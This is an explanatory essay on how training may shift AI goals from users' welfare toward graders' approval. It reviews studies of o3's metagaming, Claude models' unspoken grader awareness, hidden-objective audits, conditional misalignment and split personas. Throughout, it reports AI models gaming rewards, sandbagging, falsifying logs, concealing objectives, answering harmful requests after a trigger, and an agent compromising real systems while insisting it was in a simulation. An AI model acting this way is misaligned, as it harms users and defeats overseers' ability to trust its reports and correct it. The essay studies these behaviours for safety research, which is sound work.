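Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined how o3's chain of thought changed during training. In the study, metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what gets rewarded.

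Like the contrastive belief study, this study covered a stretch of capability training that came before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On hard engineering tasks, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general, as judged by an automatic monitor of the model's reasoning, rose on both kinds of task. The model also began to search its working environment for a grader it assumed was there.

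Metagaming seems to have increased because the model became more inclined to think about tests, not because it reasoned for longer or got better at recognizing them. In one task, where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also got no significantly better at telling evaluations from real use when asked afterwards.

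Incentives also affected evaluation awareness. In a question-answering task, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above some threshold would block its release. Several measures of evaluation awareness rose over training in this version, but not when the researchers said that a score *below* the threshold would block release. Both versions mentioned the evaluation, so the model wasn't simply repeating a stock phrase about tests.

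The model increasingly used words such as "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. It also used "Redwood," presumably from Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with AI safety. A keyword search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed much of this.

It is unclear how much this reveals about the model's goals. One transcript contains the line "we only care about grade for this conversation," which comes close to a statement of reward-seeking. But a programmer who wonders what hidden tests will check may just be trying to write software that works, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya would count the same thought in a model as metagaming. They don't claim that metagaming is harmful in itself. In a task where the model can misreport its answers to a safety board, its rate of misaligned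 actions ended up about where it began, despite much more reasoning about oversight. They also say that the reason for a misaligned action can't be read directly from the transcript. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes their reading of the transcripts. Because the transcripts are hard to follow, the growth in the counts is better evidence than any single quotation.

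Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. Between the end of capability training and the release of o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On the question-answering task with the threshold, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, the researchers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the model's turns, though such conversations mostly offer much less to speculate about than an artificial test does.

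### What written reasoning leaves out

On the log task, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the capability stretch and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. These drops could mean that safety training worked as developers would hope, or that the model learned to stop writing about its grader while still trying to satisfy it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which happened.

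A chain of thought can leave things out because the network does much of its computing in activations that never become words. Training can also change the text without changing the computation that produces the answer. If the health company penalized its assistant for mentioning ratings, the easiest change might be to stop mentioning them. Even when the text gives a cause for an answer, it may not be the real one, as the therapy chatbot's flattering explanations of its own bad advice suggested.

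Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026), the report that accompanied that model's release, describes behavior similar to that in the log task. In transcripts from early training, the model speculated about an unnamed grader, even though its instructions mentioned neither training nor grading. Most of the transcripts involved operating ordinary software on a bare computer. In one, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and reasoned about how to satisfy the grader, instead of asking what the user meant.

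Anthropic considers such cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. Anthropic found no clear instances of such open reasoning in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. This does not settle the matter, because the written reasoning is not the only evidence.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

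Anthropic also looked at the activations using a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). One part of it, the activation verbalizer, translates the activations at a single point in the text into a short English description. A researcher can therefore search for a concept without first deciding which direction in the activations represents it.

Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from throughout Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. In each, it recorded the activations at 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's own text and had the verbalizer describe them. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the activations showed awareness of a grader that the prompt hadn't suggested and the model never mentioned.

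Another classifier checked whether the awareness was *exploitative*, meaning that the model was adapting its behavior to game the grader. It flagged 0.5% of all sampled episodes. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so it doesn't imply that a tenth of the unspoken awareness was exploitative.

The 5% could be too low. If the grader occupies the model at only 1% of tokens in some episode, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including one of them:

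1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

But it could also be too high. Suppose the model never thinks about its grader, the tool wrongly reports it at one token in a thousand, and one such report is enough to flag an episode. Then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

so about 5% of episodes would be flagged by mistake. NLAs do sometimes make things up. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that these readings aren't mere hallucinations, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The classifiers are a further weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

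Even so, the result makes it hard to rely on the chain of thought alone. But the result covers training as a whole and may not describe the released model.

### Growth and suppression in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) followed within two weeks and reported a more thorough investigation. It covers two releases of the same underlying model with different safeguards. The work on grader awareness used another version of that model, and Anthropic warns that the final version could give significantly different results.

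Anthropic divided its coding environments into two groups, according to whether the risk of the model exploiting a model-based grader was high or low. Unspoken awareness of a grader was considerably more common in the high-risk group. Most of this awareness was *nominal*, meaning the model only recognized that a grader exists. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in the high-risk group.

To check whether the NLA was hallucinating this, Anthropic built probes from pairs of short prompts. One prompt in a pair said only that the assistant was writing code, and the other added, for example, that a language model would grade its style. The difference between the activations on the two prompts gives a direction, and Anthropic measured how closely the activations in real training episodes lined up with it. They lined up more closely in the high-risk environments and, within those environments,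 in the episodes that the NLA had flagged. This makes hallucination a much less likely explanation for the overall pattern, but it doesn't confirm individual readings. When Anthropic used the same kinds of tool to measure a related concept, awareness of being in an evaluation, their results correlated only weakly.

Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI had used to find the toxic persona, did not help Anthropic find grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that either the autoencoders contained no suitable component or its procedure for interpreting components was inadequate, and that the task was difficult because grader awareness is a complex concept composed of several others. This is some evidence that a goal made from familiar concepts won't necessarily be easy to read. "Grade" and "style" are familiar, but there may be no component that tracks their combination in "a language model will grade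 the style of what I am writing".

In the high-risk environments, awareness grew during training by three measures: nominal readings, exploitative readings, and a monitor that searched the written reasoning for guidelines or instructions that didn't exist. Nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness, and the monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did. So awareness grew in the activations of another company's model, as it did in o3's written reasoning, but most of it didn't appear in what that model wrote.

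Then Anthropic suppressed the representation. It took directions of the kind described above and pushed the model's activations away from them at every layer, gently enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered. It measured three habits that it believed graders had encouraged:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- advertising its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

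All three became less common, and the model earned less reward for its behavior. The reward fell most when Anthropic used the most specific direction, which came from a prompt about a style that exploits a language-model judge. The solutions stayed much the same. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior and has no reason to believe that grader awareness is significantly damaging the model's alignment.

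Grader awareness was also low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic, so the model apparently responds to something about the training environments. But when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits and the reward declined while grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also contribute to the habits.

In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, also released in June, mentions being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026), published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties in that model. Neither finding measures grader awareness directly, since a model can suspect a test without any idea of how someone will score it.

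### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In all of these cases, nobody knows the model's real objective, so nobody can tell whether the tools would reveal it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by building a model with an objective they had chosen and asking others to find it.

Researchers first trained a Claude model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate tricks.

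Four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training then had three days to investigate. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data.

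Access clearly helped, but four teams are too few to separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The data were unusually helpful because they included documents that spelled out the biases. A health assistant whose goal had drifted toward approval would have no such documents in its training data, only many star ratings. The documents may also have made the objective easier to find in the activations, since they taught the model explicit concepts for reward models and their biases. Sparse autoencoders found nothing in Mythos 5, where any such concept had to develop on its own.

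In a later study, researchers who already knew the objective could sometimes draw it out through conversation alone, by having the model write the user's side instead of the assistant's. The simulated user sometimes revealed what the assistant concealed, presumably because the training in secrecy had concentrated on the assistant.

### Representing the grader and pursuing its approval

Grader awareness is different from reward-seeking, though the two are easy to confuse. A doctor may know that patients will rate her, and even predict as she speaks that a warning about sleeping pills will lower her rating by three stars. If she gives the warning anyway, she is not pursuing high ratings. In the same way, an assistant could represent its raters perfectly without seeking their approval.

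Anthropic cautions that an NLA description shows that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In one transcript, a coding agent found a finished solution in its project's history and used it. The NLA produced a description of reasoning that has to look like good engineering and not like matching the grader. This is suggestive, but the setting already involved matching a reference solution, so the NLA could have produced this description whether or not it reflected the model's motive.

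To go further, one has to intervene. There are at least four things that a representation of the grader could be doing in the health assistant, and three interventions that would tell them apart:

| Role of the grader representation | Suppress it | Reverse the belief about what earns a high rating | Reverse that belief after settling what is good for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the assistant only registers that ratings exist | Same advice | Same advice | Same advice |
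| Trigger: signs of grading set off a fixed habit | Advice changes | Same advice | Same advice |
| Evidence: ratings help it work out what is good for the patient | Advice changes | Advice changes | Same advice |
| Target: it pursues high ratings | Advice changes | Advice changes | Advice changes |

The evidence case is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the assistant scores an answer as *a* times its estimate of the benefit to the patient, and estimates the benefit as *w* + *k r*, where *w* is what it knows from medicine, *r* is the rating it expects, and *k* is how much it trusts ratings as a sign of benefit. The score is then

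*a w* + *a k r*

Now take an assistant that ignores ratings when it estimates the benefit but wants them for their own sake, with a strength of *b*. Its score is

*a w* + *b r*

If *b* equals *a k*, the two assistants give the same advice and react the same way to any change in *r*, including its removal. They differ only once the benefit is known. If both are convinced that a careful trial has found more pills harmful for patients exactly like this man, the first assistant no longer needs the rating, so *k* drops to zero, while the second still adds *b r*.

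Anthropic's suppression experiment, which corresponds to the first intervention, shows that the grader representation has some effect, at least on three habits of presentation in one group of coding environments. It doesn't distinguish between the other three roles. The model may declare that it followed instructions because such declarations earn reward, because it treats the grader's taste as a clue to what users want, or because it has learned to write that way when a task looks like training. The lower reward doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because dropping a rewarded habit lowers reward whatever caused the habit. The result with rewritten prompts fits the last explanation, a learned trigger, fairly well, since the habits declined although awareness mostly remained.

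Suppressing a direction can also affect more than the intended concept, because a direction derived from a handful of prompts may carry other things, such as formality. In separate experiments on evaluation awareness, Anthropic pushed activations away from meaningless directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed the rate of misaligned behavior about as much as the most effective real direction did. The experiment on grader awareness had one such control. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that OpenAI had a similar problem with o3. Pushing the model's activations either way along a direction for evaluation as opposed to real use eliminated misaligned actions in some tests. They concluded that this wasn't the right concept for that model.

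The model in the audit comes closer to meeting the standard. It acted on beliefs it got from documents about five biases that training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which a fixed habit wouldn't explain. It is also hard to see how a model could mistake chocolate in an unsuitable recipe for something users want. But its makers deliberately trained it to pursue a reward model's approval, so it shows that a model can have this objective and that auditors can discover it, not that ordinary training produces it. The contrastive belief study of o3 reversed beliefs in a model that had gone through ordinary capability training, but it didn't examine activations or establish what would be best for the user.

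Anthropic suggests strengthening grader awareness and checking whether the model cheats more, but a learned trigger could produce the same result. A more decisive experiment would combine the two lines of work. Researchers could take two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about the grader, give both the same task, and tell both plainly which option is better for the user. They would then transplant only the activations that represent the grader's preference from one copy into the other. If the recipient chose the option the donor's grader rewards, even though it was worse for the user, it would be pursuing the grader's approval on that task, and the researchers would know which activations carried the belief.

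## One general goal or habits tied to context

Even if that transplant worked, it would show only that a model pursues its grader's approval on one task. Whether it does so elsewhere depends on what training changed.

Suppose the health assistant chats with patients, who rate its answers, and writes clinic reports, which pharmacists grade. In chats it tells people not to worry about taking more sleeping pills, and in reports it warns against the same dose. The assistant may have one general aim, to satisfy whoever grades it, and correct beliefs about what patients and pharmacists like. Or training may have taught it to be reassuring in chats and careful in reports, without giving it any aim that covers both.

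If the company adds a third job, an assistant with the general goal will work out what the new grader likes, while an assistant with two separate habits will reuse the habit from whichever earlier job is more similar.

### The persona selection model

The idea of separate manners builds on the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). According to this theory, a language model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, because it has to predict what real people, fictional characters and AI systems would write next. Later training refines one persona, called the Assistant, and the traits of that character largely determine what an AI assistant does.

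The theory predicts how a model will generalize from a training example. If an example pairs a question with an answer, one asks what sort of character would give that answer, and training should make the Assistant more like that character. In Bayesian terms,

P(character | question, answer) ∝ P(answer | question, character) × P(character)

Suppose the health assistant starts out 99% likely to be a careful doctor and 1% likely to be a flatterer. The flatterer would reassure the man with the sleeping pills 90% of the time, and the doctor 5% of the time. One rewarded reassurance raises the flatterer's probability from 1% to 15%, a second to 77%, and a third to 98%. Real training moves in much smaller steps. Since a flatterer praises people about everything, the assistant would also start praising bad novels.

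This explains emergent misalignment, and also some odder results that Marks and colleagues collect. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as a character living in the 19th century would. Another model, trained on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only during evaluations, added the annotations when told it was being evaluated. There is also evidence from inside the networks, where components that respond to sycophantic people in pretraining text make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers strengthen them.

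Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. The Assistant's traits might explain all of the model's behavior, or the underlying network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only because that serves those aims. The theory also allows for either explanation of the health assistant's behavior, since a wish to please graders could be one of the Assistant's traits.

### How training could split a persona

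Jan Betley (2026), in *RL creates split personas*, accepts that training refines an Assistant persona but argues that reinforcement learning also makes the persona depend on context. With enough of this training, a model adopts whatever persona is most likely to earn reward in each context. The persona includes beliefs as well as values, so a model might believe that it is in a simulation during one kind of task but not another. The post reports no new experiments, and Betley says the idea is far from proven.

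Under the proposed mechanism, a coding environment that rewards cheating teaches the model that cheating is fine, both in general and specifically in similar tasks. Other environments reward honest work, which cancels most of the general lesson but leaves part of the specific one.

A small calculation shows how this could work. The model has a score in each context, where −1 means it works honestly and +1 means it cheats. The score is the sum of a general part, which starts at −1, and a context-specific part, which starts at 0. Each training step changes both parts by the same amount, in proportion to how far the score is from the score the context rewards.

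Let *m* contexts reward cheating and *n* reward honesty, and let *G* be the total change in the general part. After long training, the score is +1 in every cheating context, so the specific part there has to be 2 − *G*. In the honest contexts it has to be −*G*. Because every step changes the general part as much as a specific part, *G* equals the sum of all the specific parts:

*G* = *m*(2 − *G*) − *n G*, so *G* = 2*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

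In a new context only the general part applies, and the score is −1 + *G*.

| Contexts that reward cheating | Contexts that reward honesty | Score where cheating pays | Score in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | +1 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 5 | +1 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | +1 | +0.82 |

With one bad environment among ten, the model cheats there and is nearly as honest in unfamiliar contexts as it was at the start. The final scores don't depend on how many examples come from each context if training runs long enough. The calculation assumes that the model can tell the contexts apart and that the unfamiliar context resembles none of them.

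Betley concludes that perhaps no amount of alignment training will make a model robustly aligned while other environments reward misalignment, but that more alignment training would probably make the bad behavior harder to learn.

### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations agree about the health assistant's usual chats and reports. They disagree when one changes the grader without changing the setting, or the setting without changing the grader:

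| Change | If the assistant has one general aim | If its habits depend on context |
|---|---|---|
| In a chat, convince it that a pharmacist will grade the answer | Warns | Reassures |
| Make a chat look like a clinic report, but convince it that the patient will rate the answer | Reassures | Warns |
| Give it an unfamiliar job and describe the grader's tastes | Follows those tastes | Acts as it would in the most similar familiar job |
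| Examine its other conduct in chats | Misbehaves only where it expects a reward | May show other traits of the same character, even unrewarded ones |

Betley gives the example of a model that learns to give one-word answers whenever a prompt contains "banana." The model could have come to believe that a grader prefers one-word answers to these prompts, but Betley doubts that it imagines any such grader.

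The table overstates the contrast. A persona can include a wish to please graders, so a model might pursue approval in coding tasks but not elsewhere. The first row would then vary by setting.

### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can learn to misbehave broadly in one context and appear well behaved in others. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient made up 20% of the set, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

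They also mixed the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment with ordinary helpful conversations, and then asked general questions that had nothing to do with code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when an instruction told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
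| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The small calculation above predicts a similar result, because a modest number of ordinary conversations can teach the model how to behave in them. A company that tested these models only with ordinary questions would find almost nothing wrong.

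When cued, the models' bad behavior was as varied as in the original work, including harmful advice and support for extreme views. This behavior has nothing to do with code, so it fits a change of character better than a narrow habit. But these models learned by imitating example answers, without a grader whose approval they could be trained to seek. The results show that a network can easily learn a context-dependent character. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning produces one too, but doesn't show that it does.

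Later ordinary training can remove most of the effect. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

Another of their experiments suggests that models sometimes respond to the words in a cue rather than its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a standing instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a standing instruction, but nearly always did with the original one. They also did so at substantial rates when the instruction told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A model acting on a belief about what someone wants should not treat an instruction and its opposite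 alike. However, the results varied greatly between training runs, and a differently worded training instruction produced models that responded only to very similar wording.

### Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning

Evidence from reinforcement learning is more relevant because there the model has a grader. Dubiński and colleagues summarize a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. In that study, models that learned to hack their rewards became broadly misaligned. After reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts, the misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task.

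This gap looks like a persona that safety training repaired in chats but not elsewhere, though a general goal could also produce it. A model that wants to satisfy its grader might expect a person or another model to judge its chats and automatic tests to judge its agentic work, and only the first kind of grader penalizes misconduct. Betley credits the researcher Johannes Treutlein with suggesting that models may behave differently depending on which kind of grader they expect. Separating these explanations would require changing the expected grader while keeping the task the same.

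A general aim becomes more likely when many different environments reward cheating, both in the small calculation and in the earlier toy model of reward-seeking. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on training Claude Opus 4.8 with a broad range of reward hacks from its production environments. A comment on Betley's post by a co-author of the contrastive belief study summarizes the outcome as a model that strongly sought reward but showed no emergent misalignment. If training had created a villainous character, the model should have shown other bad traits as well. The result is what one would expect if varied cheating teaches a model to look for reward in general, though a short summary in a comment is weak evidence.

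Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less generality in a smaller model. They gave gpt-oss-20b a character by training it to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained both the original model and the models with a trained character in coding environments where cheating was possible. On coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a trained character also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions that rewarded them for following their rules did not reduce their cheating.

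Khursheed and colleagues also used a set of mostly written tasks whose prompts state an exploitable scoring method, such as counting the grateful phrases in a thank-you note. A model with the goal of satisfying any grader should exploit these methods. But after learning to cheat at coding, the models with a trained character exploited them only about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

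Some of the cheating may have spread. One model exploited 23% of these tasks before the coding training and 37% after a version of it that mixed in ordinary chat. But the rate also rose to 30% when the researchers instead trained the model to fix bugs in environments they had not made easy to cheat. About half of the increase may therefore come from coding practice in general. The results mostly support habits tied to coding rather than one general goal, at least for a model of this size trained for only 50 steps.

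The rate of severe misalignment on general questions stayed at or below 0.5% for all of these models after every kind of training. If reinforcement learning gave them a separate persona for coding, that persona was probably more like an employee who cuts corners than someone who wants to hurt people.

### A trigger that mentions the grader

In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues made the cue itself about a grader. Starting with the original gpt-oss-20b, they began some requests with a short paragraph in which a user called John claims to be one of the graders on the model's training run. John says he gives low scores to hedging and partial answers, and asks the model to keep the conversation secret. Training rewarded full answers to harmful requests when John's paragraph came first, and penalized such answers when it didn't.

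By the end of training, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of new harmful requests with the paragraph and to under 1% without it. Midway through, it had also answered up to a third of the requests without the paragraph. This is expected under Betley's mechanism, because the model learns the general lesson first and then cancels it. In the small calculation with one context of each kind and equal practice in both, the score where honesty is rewarded rises from −1 to about −0.6 before it returns to −1.

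The final behavior fits both explanations, since training rewarded what a model trying to please John would do. In 94% of the harmful answers, the model cited the grader's preference in its reasoning as a reason to comply. So Khursheed and colleagues tried other openings. In some, the user described the same role in different words, gave a different name, or denied being a grader. In one, John added that he was off duty and that nobody was scoring the conversation.

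The harmful answers carried over to similar openings, including one that shared none of the trigger words, which shows that the model responds to more than particular words. They carried over less to openings that negated John's claim. This could mean that the model no longer expects a reward, or that these openings are less like the one in training.

The off-duty opening is closer to a test of motive. If the model's goal is a high score, it has no reason to please John when he isn't scoring, but a habit tied to graders would still lead it to comply. However, the model may not believe John, and in training, full answers always earned reward when he was present. A better test would keep John on duty and tell the model that he scores full answers low and refusals high. If the model then refused, its behavior would depend on what the grader rewards, as it did in the contrastive belief study.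 The experiment was a single training run on a model without character training, so even a clear result would need repeating.

### Excuses and beliefs that suit the task

A model may mention the grader in its written reasoning because the grader matters to its choice, or because mentioning the grader gives it a convenient excuse. Betley points out that a well-behaved model will almost never write that it is about to do something bad, and training can't reinforce reasoning that doesn't occur. Claims that the user really wants the shortcut, or that nothing is real, occur more often, so training can reinforce them. A stronger good character should therefore lead to more motivated reasoning. Betley suggests that "the grader would want this" may be another such excuse, but gives only about a 30% chance that this explains what researchers have observed.

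Khursheed and colleagues found the predicted difference in a related experiment, where training rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as math problems. In the models with a trained character, 92% of harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, such as one model's description of a homemade blade as "just a small weapon." The figure for the original model was 34%, and it often gave no justification.

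But excuses alone can't explain the results for o3. In the promise experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model looking for an excuse to finish the task would have found another one. The co-author also commented that reasoning about graders seems to earn more reward by the end of training, and that some of it occurs where there is no misbehavior to justify. This is the best evidence for an aim that responds to new information about the grader, although the effect varied greatly between task sets. According to the co-author, such behavior always depends on the kind of task.

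Betley's main example of a belief tied to context is an incident with Claude Mythos 5. In a cybersecurity exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but because of an error it did. The model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while insisting in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Betley argues that if training environments reward break-ins and never penalize attacks on the real internet, a model gains nothing in training by recognizing that the internet is real.

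Anthropic's later investigation of this incident and three others, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), partly supports this account. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the model's tool outputs one at a time, the copies were much more likely than the model in the middle of the task to take them as signs of a real system. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

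However, Anthropic did not find the cause that Betley's account requires. Biased reasoning of this kind appeared in some reinforcement learning transcripts, but it did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. It also became rarer from one production model to the next. These averages could hide an increase in a few environments, but the incident is weaker support for split personas than it first appears.

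The incident doesn't show a general goal of pleasing graders either, since Mythos 5 seems mostly to have been trying hard to finish its task. The grader seems to have mattered more in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organization that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

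### Whether a goal moved at all

How much of this counts as retargeting depends on what changed in each context. Take the earlier formula for how the health assistant scores an answer, but let the two weights differ from one context *k* to another:

*a*ₖ × (expected benefit to the patient) + *b*ₖ × (expected rating)

If the assistant has acquired one general aim, *b* has risen and *a* has fallen in every context. This is full retargeting, and the company could detect it in any setting where it can separate welfare from ratings.

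If training has split the persona, *a* and *b* may have changed only in chats, while the assistant still cares about patients when it writes reports. It would be misleading to say that *the* assistant's goal moved. The company would have to measure each setting separately, since a good result in one would be weak evidence about the others. The chat persona might also have no such goal concept. If it reassures people regardless of what it believes about harm or ratings, it has lost its concern for welfare without gaining one for approval.

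A third possibility is that *a* and *b* stay the same everywhere and only the expected benefit changes. The assistant might come to believe, whenever an anxious person asks about pills, that the dose is probably low and a little more will do no harm. Its advice would be as bad as if it aimed at ratings. But if someone convinced it that the pills were dangerous for this man, it would warn him, so its choice still depends on his welfare. Mythos 5 may have been in a similar state, since it stopped once it could no longer maintain that the internet was simulated.

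Such a model has kept its goal, by the definition of retargeting. That may not reassure the company, because training that rewards a convenient belief tends to make the belief harder to correct. But it changes what the company should look for. A test of whether the assistant cares about patients would find that it does. The company would find the fault only by comparing what the assistant believes about the pills while advising the man with what it believes about them during a pharmacology exam.

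The results for o3 are hard to explain without some general responsiveness to graders, at least in coding. The experiments with gpt-oss-20b, however, show that cheating can stay largely within the kind of task that rewarded it. A mixture seems most likely, with *b* high in settings where pleasing the grader has been rewarded and low in many others. How far grader-pleasing spreads probably depends on how many different environments reward it. None of these experiments started with a model whose choices had been shown to depend on people's welfare and then showed a general concern for approval replacing that dependence.

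## Ways to keep a goal on the intended concept

Developers can try to prevent a goal from shifting from welfare to approval before anyone has clearly observed such a shift. A remedy can target any of the four conditions behind the argument for expecting one: graders make predictable mistakes, the model knows what graders like, the concept of approval is about as easy for the model to use as the concept of welfare, and training strengthens whichever concept earns more reward.

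### More accurate grading

If graders made no predictable mistakes, approval would predict the training signal no better than welfare does. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model explains decisions by citing the features behind them. After 150 training steps with an exact grader, its average score on new problems rose from 0.731 to 0.871. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three would do. The flawed grader's scores did not reflect this padding. Another kind of flaw did no harm, so not all grading mistakes create pressure to exploit them.

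The health company can't afford to have doctors grade every conversation, but having them grade a random share may be enough. In the earlier example with 10,000 ratings, patients reward reassurance in 90% of the cases where welfare and approval conflict. Suppose doctors' ratings replace patients' ratings in a random share *s* of conversations, and doctors always grade according to welfare. In the conflicting cases, a warning then earns a good rating with probability *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), and reassurance with probability 0.9(1 − *s*). The warning does better when *s* is above 44%. If each doctor's rating counts ten times as much as a patient's, the threshold falls to 7.4%. But the assistant must be unable to predict which conversations the doctors will grade, or it can learn to warn people only in those.

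AI systems could also help with grading. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking when one model proposes a solution, a second criticizes or supports it, and a third judges. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded the second model for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but the second model improved only slowly. A critic that knows the right answer may therefore not be enough if the judge is hard to convince.

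Even perfect grading can't separate concepts that still agree, such as welfare and the verdicts of doctors who never make a mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar point about training with automatic graders. If the grader is the only source of feedback, even a complete record of the prompts, answers, labels and gradients can't reveal which answers are truly correct, because different assignments of correctness fit the same record. When the data can't separate two concepts, the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily or already uses. Better grading is therefore more likely to protect an existing concern for welfare than to create one.

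Accurate labels don't guarantee an accurate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the use of a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Hacking was worse when the reward model had learned from noisy labels or less data, but it sometimes appeared with clean labels too.

### Stopping or limiting updates

Developers could also accept a flawed grader and limit how long it shapes the goal. Steven Byrnes explores this in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), for a hypothetical AI with separate learning algorithms for beliefs and desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes its beliefs, while finding a new activity rewarding changes its desires. The algorithm for desires continues to fit them more closely to the reward, including the reward's mistakes. Developers might therefore switch that algorithm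 off at some point and let the AI keep learning about the world.

Stopping early works only if the AI learns the intended goal before it learns the grader's mistakes, and Byrnes doubts that it would. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what others believe. He expects the AI to learn the second one first, because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it misleading them. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong goal. The health assistant may be more likely to learn the intended goal first if it imitates good doctors before it gets any ratings.

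Byrnes calls too much updating *over-sculpting* and too little *under-sculpting*. Over-sculpting makes the goal fit the grader, which may have happened to the chatbot that learned to encourage dependent users. Under-sculpting leaves the goal crude, like the CoinRun agent's.

A goal that developers freeze early also depends on accidents, such as what the AI learned first. A more serious problem, according to Byrnes, is that concepts such as human flourishing are loose bundles of associations, which can conflict in new situations. For example, an AI that wants people to flourish might have to decide whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person would think it over and consult their moral feelings, but an AI without human social instincts might decide almost at random. A health assistant that learned its concept of welfare from cases like sprained ankles may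 have little idea what to say to a dying patient who would rather have less pain than more time.

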